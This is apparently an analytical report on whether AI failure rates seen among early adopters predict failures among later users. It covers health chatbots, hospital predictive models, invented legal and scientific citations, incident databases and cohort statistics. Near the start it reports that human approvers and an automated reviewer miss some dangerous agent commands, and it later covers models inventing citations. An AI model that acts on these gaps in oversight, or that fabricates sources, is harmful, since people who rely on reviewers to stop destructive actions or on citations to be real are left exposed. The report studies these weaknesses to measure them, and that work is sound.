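The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because the files were not theirs. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change. In August 2026 it began making an automated reviewer, instead of manual approval, the default for individual and team subscribers. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The programmer and blogger Willison accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions does not keep them safe, but points out that the automated reviewer let 11% through.

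When predicting later failures from early ones, the change matters more than the exact numbers. If real use resembles the experiment, the share of dangerous commands that get through has fallen from 86% to 11%, and newcomers benefit from their first session. Supervision can improve as a product spreads because the developer builds it in. However, the reviewer looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A script that applies the wrong tax rule without any visible error would probably pass, and the user is still the only person in a position to notice.

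### Chatbots and high-stakes questions

People began using chatbots for serious matters without waiting for them to spread from programmers to hospitals. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or over 200 million people, asks about healthcare in a given week, and more than 40 million ask every day. These questions include between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including claims, prices and coverage.

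Independent surveys confirm that this use is widespread in the United States. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The last group matters most for uncaught failures, because someone a chatbot wrongly reassures may never see the doctor who would have caught the error.

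KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked 1,343 US adults in February and March whether they had followed up with a professional after consulting an AI tool. Of those who had used one for physical health, 58% had followed up, compared with 42% of those who had used one for mental health. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards, so well over half of these young users did not follow up.

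Not every question needs a doctor, and people who see one may not mention what the chatbot said. West Health reports more reassuringly that 84% of recent AI health users still saw a healthcare provider. But they may have seen the provider about a different problem, so KFF's question comes closer to measuring whether anyone checked the chatbot's advice. According to OpenAI, seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours, when no doctor's office is open to confirm an urgent answer.

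Although the stakes were high early, the people who ask chatbots about health still look like early adopters. Pew found that 44% of college graduates use chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people who did not go beyond high school. The share is 48% among upper-income adults and 28% among lower-income adults. By age, it is 44% among people under 30 and 17% among those 65 and over. The mix of users may already be changing. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and older and first-time users.

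If health chatbots spread among poorer people, supervision would probably weaken. In KFF's poll, 32% of AI health users with household incomes below $40,000 said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for asking AI, compared with 19% of all AI health users. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30% vs. 14%). People who use a chatbot because they can't see a doctor are the least likely to have a doctor who corrects its errors. Spread among older people could have the opposite effect, since they follow up more often. Wider use of health chatbots may therefore change the stakes little, but it could raise or lower the chance that someone catches an error.

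Professionals have more to lose from an AI error than people asking at home, which may make them more reluctant to use it. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*. Legal and professional liability was one factor in whether they would use an AI tool. One interviewee said that an uncaught mistake can have serious consequences and that an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain than a human's. Another called it "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest why the assumption that early use is low-stakes fits professionals better than the public. A lawyer can lose a licence over a false citation, a deterrent that doesn't apply to a tenant asking a chatbot about an eviction notice.

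### Which hospitals test their models

US hospitals have used predictive AI, such as software that estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, long enough for researchers to compare earlier and later adopters. The US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025) reports that the most common use in 2024 was predicting the risks and health of inpatients. The fastest-growing uses were simplifying billing and scheduling appointments. Use spread from decisions about very sick people towards office work, so the average stakes per use may have fallen.

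Supervision gives more cause for concern. A model that works well in the hospital where it was developed may do worse on patients with different illnesses or records. A hospital can check for this by running the model on its own patients' data and comparing the predictions with what happened. In a 2025 article in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using predictive models without reporting a local accuracy test.

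EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias* drew on responses from 2,425 acute care hospitals. Among those with predictive models, 92% used them to predict inpatients' risks and 44% to recommend treatments, so the lack of bias testing extended beyond trivial software.

Hospitals that developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test models locally. Most hospitals do not build their own, and 79% of those using predictive models had some from the company that supplies their electronic records. Paige Nong, the lead author, told the University of Minnesota that better-funded hospitals can often design models around their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while hospitals with fewer resources buy products that may not suit their patients.

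Hospitals that have not yet adopted tend to be the kinds that test less. Adoption rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, but ASTP found that small, rural and independent hospitals lagged behind. If they test as rarely as similar hospitals that adopted earlier, the overall rate of local testing will fall as adoption spreads, even if no hospital cuts back. This composition effect would not necessarily be large. For example, if another 20% of all hospitals adopted and only 40% of them tested for accuracy, the testing rate among adopters would fall from 61% to 56%.

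ASTP's newer data show that most hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias in 2024 and monitored them after introduction. Fewer did so for all or most of their models, so a hospital counted as testing may have tested only one of several. An initial test can also go out of date, and doctors have previously let monitoring lapse when a drug spread into ordinary practice. These surveys show who is likely to notice an error, which is only one factor in expected harm. They did not measure how often the models were wrong.

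### When doctors receive wrong advice

Even a conscientious reviewer can make things worse by trusting the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answers, including when the reviewer would have judged better alone. It is particularly dangerous in medicine, law and finance, where the usual safeguard is a professional who signs off on the result.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan, conducted from June to August 2025. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some in which the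 researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions.

The physician Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, gives the results. The mistakes were in three of the six cases, and doctors were free to accept, modify or reject any suggestion. Those with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. For the doctors' first-choice diagnosis the gap was 18.3 percentage points. (Patel describes the difference in average scores as 14 points, which may be an adjusted estimate, since the raw difference is 11.6.)

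The averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, flawed advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points. The effect on doctors who read the advice was probably larger, because some doctors never consulted it.

It is less clear how much of this was automation bias, because the comparison group had correct AI advice and no group worked without AI. Some of the gap could have arisen because correct advice raised scores, rather than because wrong advice lowered them. The flawed suggestions did little harm if doctors working alone would have scored 75%, but caused nearly all of the gap if they would have scored 84%.

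In the trial, trained doctors who were free to ignore the AI did not reliably screen out its errors. This doesn't establish Patel's conclusion that automation bias is a problem of neurobiology rather than education. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how untrained doctors would have done. Training may have reduced automation bias a good deal and still left much of it.

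Half of the cases in the flawed group contained a planted mistake, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. Frequent mistakes might make doctors suspicious, in which case they would catch a smaller share when errors are rare. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers similarly fell after dozens of routine prompts, although they were programmers approving commands, not doctors making diagnoses. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague, and has more at stake than a score.

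Given these experiments, the mere presence of a reviewer is little reassurance. Anthropic's API study found a human apparently involved in 73% of tool calls, but that figure doesn't show how many dangerous actions those people would stop. If they caught dangerous actions as often as the paid testers did, they would stop about 10% of all such actions, compared with about 66% if their catch rate were 90%.

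A reviewer who has to sign off on everything but lacks the time or knowledge to disagree is likely to provide relatively weak supervision. Supervision can therefore decline even when the written procedure stays the same. For example, two hospitals might both report that a clinician reviews every AI summary, but the early adopter assigns an enthusiastic specialist to compare each one with the patient's notes, while the later adopter adds that duty to an already full shift.

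A hospital can estimate the difference by planting known errors in a safe test, as both experiments did, and counting how many its reviewers catch. The test should use the staff and workload of the later setting, and the errors should be rare enough that reviewers don't learn to expect them.

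## Which failures and users are missing from the record

A tester who plants errors knows how many there were to find, but nobody knows the total in ordinary use. Most evidence on AI failures outside experiments comes from complaints, press reports, court decisions and usage logs, all of which miss some failures and some users.

### From an error to an entry in a record

For an error to enter a record, someone has to notice it, trace it to the AI system and report it, and someone has to keep the report. If each share below is a share of the failures that passed the previous step, then

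Recorded failures = failures × share noticed × share traced × share reported × share kept

Users' expertise affects every step by which a failure enters the record. One example is a 2024 Wisconsin appeal in a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. A credit union pointed out that its opponent, who had no lawyer, was citing cases that did not exist. Her reply cited eight new cases, four of which also appeared to be fictitious. Even after the warning, she apparently could not tell which cases were real.

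Tracing an error to an AI system requires knowing that one was involved. A Spanish lawyer who submitted 19 invented Constitutional Court judgments blamed a database error. The court held that their origin was irrelevant because the lawyer had a duty to check them either way. That settled the disciplinary case but left no way to attribute the failure to a particular product.

Experts may be less likely than novices to report failures, since they have more to lose. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, recounts the case of a Colorado lawyer who discovered a problem with AI-generated citations before a hearing, did not alert the court and falsely blamed an intern. A programmer who fixes a bad line of code in a minute may also tell nobody, but only because the fix was so quick. But when experts do report a failure, they can usually say what they asked and what went wrong, so a developer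 is more likely to keep the report.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 500 | 1,500 |
| Noticed | 400 | 450 |
| Traced to the AI | 360 | 270 |
| Reported | 90 | 27 |
| Kept | 72 | 18 |

If novices replaced the experts, actual failures would triple, but recorded failures would fall by three quarters. A developer who looked only at the reports would think the system had become four times as reliable.

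The example assumes that users have to notice errors themselves. If a pharmacist or an opposing lawyer checks the result, the bias can reverse, because expert users correct their errors without recording them, while novices pass theirs on to a checker who records them.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and alleged harms involving AI, groups press reports about the same event under one incident number and names the organisations involved. One entry combines 45 reports about OpenAI's alleged failure to alert Canadian police to a user's violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies more on automation, using software to search the news for articles about AI incidents and hazards.

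Because both depend heavily on the press, an error usually has to pass all four steps and then interest a journalist. Journalists will take an interest in a school shooting, but probably not in a patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice and feels ill for two days, even if this happens thousands of times.

Neither collection can supply a failure rate, because its editors don't know how often people used the systems without incident. Developers have better figures on use, but they publish them irregularly and in different units. A rising count may therefore mean that systems fail more often per use, that more people use them, that more reporters are looking for failures, or that editors have widened their definition of an incident. If incidents double while use quadruples, the failure rate has halved. A falling count is just as hard to interpret, because newspapers report a type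 of failure less once it becomes familiar.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 AI failures documented in verifiable public sources and judged 53% of them "silent", meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This is one researcher's classification of a small sample. The sample includes only failures that somebody eventually found, so the share of all failures that go unnoticed for that long is probably higher.

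### Invented citations in court

Outsiders can see AI errors most easily in court filings. Charlotin began his database in April 2025, after finding little data on how often AI tools invent legal sources. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A case generally qualifies only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, most often a citation to a nonexistent case. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to cover fake citations that no court discussed.

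People representing themselves account for most entries. In the data file of 12 October, Vaquill counted 1,492 US cases, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. In Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% of entries involve self-represented people and 18% involve lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes errors more often.

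*Pro Se Automation*, a study of US federal courts, found that people without lawyers filed 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run level of about 11%. If they also account for about 60% of the decisions on invented citations, a tentative calculation would put their rate per case at roughly seven times that of everyone else.

That figure would be hard to defend because the database also covers state courts, cases with lawyers on both sides generate more documents, and nobody knows how many filings in either group involved AI. The last gap is the most serious, because calculating an AI system's failure rate requires the number of AI-assisted filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports, from the same federal data, that one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* estimates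 that the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting in Santa Clara County rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings.

To calibrate their detectors, the Stanford researchers needed filings that AI had certainly helped to write, and they took them from Charlotin's database. Their examples of AI-assisted writing therefore come from people whom a court had caught. A lawyer who rewrites an AI draft and checks every citation may produce text that looks quite different. The researchers call their estimates conservative, and the estimates probably miss some careful users.

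The trend is also hard to interpret. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. He may be right, although improvement was not steady before 2026. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive default models in the free version of ChatGPT on the same 92 legal drafting prompts. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The paper did not test 2026 models.

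Delay accounts for some of the apparent decline. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and the time of Robert's article, but it had only 117 from the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will presumably rise as more decisions come in. Errors may also be shifting to forms that are harder to catch. Looking up a citation is enough to reveal that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find that it was cited for something it never held.

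People have drawn opposite conclusions from this database. When it had about 712 cases, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford said in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that the problem was "metastasizing in size". When it had more than three times as many, Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. He was presumably comparing them with the much larger number of filings, while she was looking at the growth. U.S. entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, but lawyers' use of AI was growing too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

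Even the number of cases depends on who keeps the list. Charlotin's list had 1,058 US cases at the start of June 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 889 on the legal research service Lexis and 797 on its rival Westlaw by searching for the warning labels that each attaches to such decisions. The librarian's automatic alert for new Westlaw cases stopped working when Westlaw reworded its label, so to anyone relying on it, new cases would have seemed to stop.

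For most entries, the database cannot show which product failed. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers listed the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT was named most often, but it may also be the tool lawyers use most.

### Why courts catch what others miss

A litigant's opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. A citation either leads to a real case or does not, and a judge who finds a fake one will often say so in a written decision that publishers index and keep. Liu and colleagues describe how checking falls to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges when the person filing has not done it. They also note that self-represented people are the least equipped to detect invented citations, since they lack commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make cases up. Such users would drop out at the first step in the table above, but in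 court their errors remain visible because other people notice them.

Few other settings combine these features. When a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice, gets wrong advice and moves out, no opponent has a reason to point out the error. Even in court, most recorded errors are ones that someone caught before they affected the outcome. A fake case that persuaded a judge would be a worse failure and less likely to appear in the record.

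Invented references get into scientific papers, where checks are weaker. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large indexes of publications. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the study counted only the excess over the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of biomedical journal articles and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of social science and law papers. The study estimates a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025.

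Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. They also followed biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained in the published versions.

The audit examined papers regardless of whether anyone had complained, so it compares novices and experts more fairly than the court records do. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last authors who had published 62.1% less before 2023 than those of similar papers. In the biomedical journals, the gap was 27.4%. Closer scrutiny of newer researchers' papers can't explain this difference, but newer researchers may use AI more, which could explain part of it. The difference therefore doesn't establish that they fail more often per use.

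*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports a second audit, in which Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Because these are rates per paper, growth in the number of papers cannot explain the tenfold rise. The audit could not establish that AI invented all the fabricated references, since some may come from businesses that sell fake papers.

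### Users who have quit

Usage logs record successes as well as failures, so they can show what share of uses fail. But they omit people who have stopped using the system. If those people had different results from the people who stayed, conclusions drawn only from the people who stayed will suffer from survivorship bias. Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison of longer-term and newer users missed people who had signed up a year earlier and since quit.

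An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, so the average is 70%. Six months later, 45 of the first group and 20 of the second are still using the system. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the average success rate among those who remain is about 74%. Although nobody has improved, the remaining users' success rate is almost 4 percentage points higher than that of a fresh group of sign-ups, about the same gap that Anthropic found after its full set of controls. Survivorship could therefore explain Anthropic's result under plausible assumptions, though the example doesn't show that it does.

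When people who get poor results stop using a system, its measured failure rate partly reflects those for whom it happened to work, so it looks safer for newcomers than it is. This bias could shrink as use spreads. Early adopters can go back to their old way of working, but employees whose firms require the tool have to keep using it. Their failures stay in the logs, so the measured rate could rise even if new users' initial results were the same as before.

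A developer can reduce the problem by following everyone who signed up in a given week, including those who leave, and reporting their results from the first session onwards. This still won't show what would have happened to the people who left if they had stayed, but asking a sample of them why they quit would show whether failures drove them away.

### Developers who would not work without AI

The heaviest users can be missing too. In a February update, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, described how their absence undermined an experiment on programmers' productivity. Its first study, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

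The developers submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, chiefly because developers kept themselves or some of their tasks out of the study before random assignment. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it doesn't correct for the tasks developers held back.

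Suppose AI would save 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 40% on another 30, all equally long. The true average saving would be 15.5%. If developers withhold 20 of the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will find a saving of about 9%, however carefully researchers assign the rest.

METR judged that the selection probably biased its measured speedup downwards. It thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have contributed to the selection. Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

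The experiment measured time rather than failures, but a study of failure rates would have the same problem if it asked people to do without AI. It would lose the people who rely on AI most, who may give it harder work and check less of it. Usage logs have the opposite problem, because heavy users contribute more conversations and people who quit stop contributing any. Combining the two sources wouldn't necessarily cancel the biases, since the people missing from one may differ from those missing from the other in skill, tasks and willingness to check.

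METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as fixed tasks that researchers choose. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the work where AI helps most, but the sample would still exclude people who refuse to take part.

### What better records need

A near-miss log records errors that someone caught before they did harm. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report in time. For AI, such a log would be particularly useful during early adoption, when expert users may be catching most of the errors. If a pharmacist corrects a chatbot's wrong dose, the error won't appear in a database of harms. If the pharmacist logs it, along with how the error came to light, the developer learns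 what could happen when people use the system without a pharmacist.

Failure reports still need a denominator, and the simplest way to get one is to check a random sample of uses, whether or not anyone has complained. Courts could do this by verifying every citation in a few hundred randomly chosen filings. AI could do much of the work, although people would have to review its findings. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a Claude Code agent running Opus 4.8 found 62.8% of planted citation errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged were actually wrong. Half of the test excerpts from legal briefs contained planted errors, so a larger share of the passages it flagged in ordinary filings would probably be false alarms. Checks of briefs written before ChatGPT also found more than ten human citation errors, so a court would need a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did. Without such samples, analysts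 can at best put bounds on the number of unreported failures.

Reporting duties address a different weakness: people who know about a failure may prefer to keep quiet. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely. Someone must still notice the harm and connect it to the AI, and the duty doesn't cover near misses.

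The duty will have little practical effect for some time, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). Until then, hospitals and banks that want these records will mostly have to ask for them in their supplier contracts.

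## Why early failure rates can also be too high

Unreported failures and departed users tend to make a measured failure rate too low, but other features of early use push it up. The first users get the product before its makers have fixed the obvious faults, and they have had no time to learn how to use it. Many also try it because they have a difficult job for it. Their failure rate may therefore overstate the rate among later users.

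### Harder tasks

Longer tasks fail more often. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations from Claude's consumer app and a million API records, all from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and judged whether the task had succeeded. In the API records, the success rate fell from about 60% for tasks of under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The rate fell much more slowly with task length in the app, probably because each API record contains a single request and response, while app users can correct Claude and break the work into steps.

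Failure rates also vary by task. Claude judged 61% of software development conversations in the app successful, compared with 78% of conversations about managing everyday life. If 10% of all uses moved from software development to managing everyday life, that shift alone would lower the overall failure rate by 1.7 percentage points.

Some such shift took place over the following three months. By February 2026, personal conversations had risen from 35% to 42% of use in the app, according to Anthropic. The schooling needed to understand a typical request fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the average US wage for the kind of work involved fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Anthropic attributes part of this to an influx of casual users, and sees the usual pattern in which early adopters have specific, valuable uses and later users make more casual requests, such as asking for sports results.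 But the changes are small and also have other causes. Students in some countries were on holiday, and programmers were moving their work from the app to Claude Code, which removes hard tasks from the app's figures even though programmers are still doing them.

Use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, shifted in the opposite direction. Hicks and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of its conversations between April and September 2024. Requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%, and more complex research from 13% to 19%. New users accounted for most of the change. The two products may differ because people probably first used a search engine's chatbot for searches, while many of Claude's first users were programmers.

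Harder tasks don't always fail more often, because users choose what to attempt. In the app, success fell only from 70% on requests that needed less than a high-school education to 66% on college-level ones. Longer-standing Claude users bring more demanding work than newcomers but succeed more often, partly because of the tasks they choose. Early technical work can also be high-stakes, and some of the most serious recorded agent failures of 2026 happened in developers' own testing.

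### When the product improves

Bug fixes, safeguards such as Claude Code's automated reviewer, and better models can lower the failure rate for every kind of user. But new versions are not always better, as ChatGPT's uneven record of inventing citations shows.

Claude Code users' success rates rose between October 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and Anthropic estimates, by comparison with freelance job postings, that the value of the average session rose by 27%. Value is only a rough guide to difficulty, but the higher success rates don't seem to have come from users switching to trivial tasks.

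A model can also improve without its measured success rate rising. Appel and colleagues point out that users may respond to a better model by giving it harder versions of the same task.

Even when new users experience more failures than existing ones, the overall failure rate falls if the system improves enough to outweigh the change in users. In this invented example, a cohort is everyone who signed up in the same year, and the developer releases a new version each year.

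| Signed up in | Uses per year | Year 1 (version 1) | Year 2 (version 2) | Year 3 (version 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Year 2 | 2,000 | – | 16% | 9% |
| Year 3 | 3,000 | – | – | 12% |
| Everyone | | 20% | 15% | 10% |

The overall failure rate has halved, but on version 3 the newest users, who joined in year 3, fail 12% of the time, twice as often as the original users. The first year's rate of 20% was too high a forecast for these new users. A developer who instead tested version 3 on the original users would have forecast 6%, which is too low. The failure rate among early adopters can therefore be too high or too low a forecast for later users, depending on when the developer measures it. The number of failures has also tripled, from 200 to 600 a year, because use has grown faster than the failure rate has fallen.

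An overall average can even move in the opposite direction from every group's average, as it did in the earlier example of experts and novices. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found it on Reddit, where the average comment became about 15% shorter between 2009 and 2014. Yet within each yearly cohort, after an initial drop, the users who were still active wrote longer comments over time. Later cohorts lowered the overall average because they wrote shorter comments from the start and had far more members.

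### Date, sign-up and tenure

The invented table doesn't reveal why the newest users do worst on version 3. They may be less skilled or have less suitable tasks, or they may simply have had less practice. The data alone can't settle it, because for every use

date = sign-up date + tenure

Suppose each of the three has a steady effect. Counting in years from the start, the failure rate F is then

F = m + p × date + c × sign-up date + e × tenure

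Here m is the starting rate, p is the yearly effect of product changes (and of anything else that changes with the date), c is the difference between one cohort and the next, and e is the effect of a year's experience. Replacing the date with sign-up date plus tenure gives

F = m + (p + c) × sign-up date + (p + e) × tenure

In the table, the failure rate among new users falls by 4 points a year (20%, 16%, 12%), so p + c = −4. Each cohort's own rate falls by 7 points a year, so p + e = −7. The data determine these two sums, but not p, c and e individually.

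One explanation is that later cohorts are weaker. In this case, product improvements lower the failure rate by 7 points each year, experience has no effect, and each cohort's failure rate is 3 points higher than the previous cohort's (p = −7, c = 3, e = 0). Another explanation is that users improve with practice. In this case, product improvements lower the rate by 4 points each year, each year of experience lowers it by another 3, and the cohorts are equally able (p = −4, c = 0, e = −3). Both explanations reproduce every number in the table exactly.

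Sociologists have long had the same problem separating the effects of age, historical period and birth cohort. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, explain that adding any number to the age and cohort slopes and subtracting it from the period slope leaves the model's fit unchanged. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* notes that the problem remains even if researchers observe the whole population, so collecting more data doesn't help.

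If all the trends continue, the next year's newcomers will fail 8% of the time whether weaker cohorts or practice explains the gap. But the forecasts differ if the developer stops at version 3 and keeps admitting people. If cohorts are getting weaker, the next newcomers will fail 15% of the time and won't improve. If practice explains the gap, their failure rate will start at 12% and fall to 9% after a year. The developer would have good reason to slow the release in the first case, but might only need to offer some training in the second.

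Real usage data have the same ambiguity. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT users become more active the longer they have been signed up, and attributes this to both better models and users discovering new uses. Following a cohort over time shows only the combined effect of the two.

The Copilot study followed 11,905 people and found that individuals changed little over their time with the chatbot. The share of tasks they completed rose by only 0–2%, and the heaviest users had behaved differently from the start. This is evidence against the idea that practice improves results, but task completion is a weak measure. Human raters often disagreed about whether a task was complete, so Hicks and Tomlinson treat completion mainly as a sign that the user had asked for something concrete.

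They conclude that newcomers with different habits caused the trends across all users. That is the simplest reading, but it assumes that neither the date nor experience had much effect. Changes to Copilot could instead have led everyone to make more complex requests while individuals went back to simpler ones as the novelty wore off, so that the two effects cancelled out in each person's record. There is a little evidence that individuals' use did become simpler, since people later used Copilot for 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), which followed 7,955 chatbot users, also found that habits settle early, but it found some changes in how people wrote after the model was updated.

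### How to separate the explanations

A developer can measure the effect of a new version by keeping a random sample of users on the old one. On any day, the two groups have the same mix of sign-up dates and tenures, so a difference in failure rates comes from the version. Freezing the product for everyone would be less reliable because other things also change with the date. Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. But if the old version is less safe, the developer has to weigh the value of the information against the risk to the people left on it.

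A developer can isolate the effect of experience by randomising access dates. If it admits people from a waiting list in random order, those admitted in January and those admitted in June should be similar. When both groups use the same version on the same day in June, a difference in their failure rates reflects the January group's five extra months of use.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a similar comparison that Google built for its search ads. One group saw a changed ad system for months. Every day, Google also showed the changed system to a new random sample of people who normally saw the old one. Both groups had the same ad system that day, so any difference in how readily they clicked came from what they had seen before. Google found strong effects of this kind on smartphones and cut the number of ads there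 by about half over two years.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, write the comparison as

effect of t days' experience = average on day t for people admitted on day 0 − average on day t for people admitted on day t

They then repeat it for other pairs of entry dates and give the more precise estimates more weight. In their simulations, this made the confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's method.

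Random admission does not remove survivorship bias, because some of the January group may have quit by June. In another of the simulations, a new feature had almost no long-run effect on the users who remained but did damage overall because it drove others away. A waiting list also contains only people who wanted early access, so it can show how much practice helps them but not how they differ from people who would never have joined.

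Following the same users removes differences between people, but it measures only the sum p + e, which is −7 in the example under both explanations. Comparing old and new users on a single day measures e − c, which is −3 under both. Following users while they stay on one version comes closer to isolating the effect of experience.

If experiments are impossible, the timing of product changes can help separate the effect of a better product from the effect of users' practice. Steady trends can't be separated, but Fosse and Winship show that bends and jumps can be attributed. If the failure rate drops in every cohort in the week of a release, the new version is a much better explanation than practice, which would have to improve everyone at once.

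An analyst can set limits on the steady part by assuming the direction of each effect. If the product never gets worse, practice never hurts and later cohorts are never better than earlier ones, then the product in the example must lower the failure rate by 4 to 7 points a year. Each cohort's failure rate is 0 to 3 points higher than that of the cohort before it, and a year of experience lowers the rate by 0 to 3 points.

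These assumptions need their own evidence. Practice usually helps, as it does for surgeons learning a new operation, but uncaught failures could rise with experience if users stop checking. Later users could fail less often than earlier ones if their requests are easier. Without the assumption about later cohorts, each new cohort in the example could be from 4 points better to 3 points worse than the last, so we could not even tell from the table whether newcomers are more prone to failure.

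## What happened when medical treatments and tools spread

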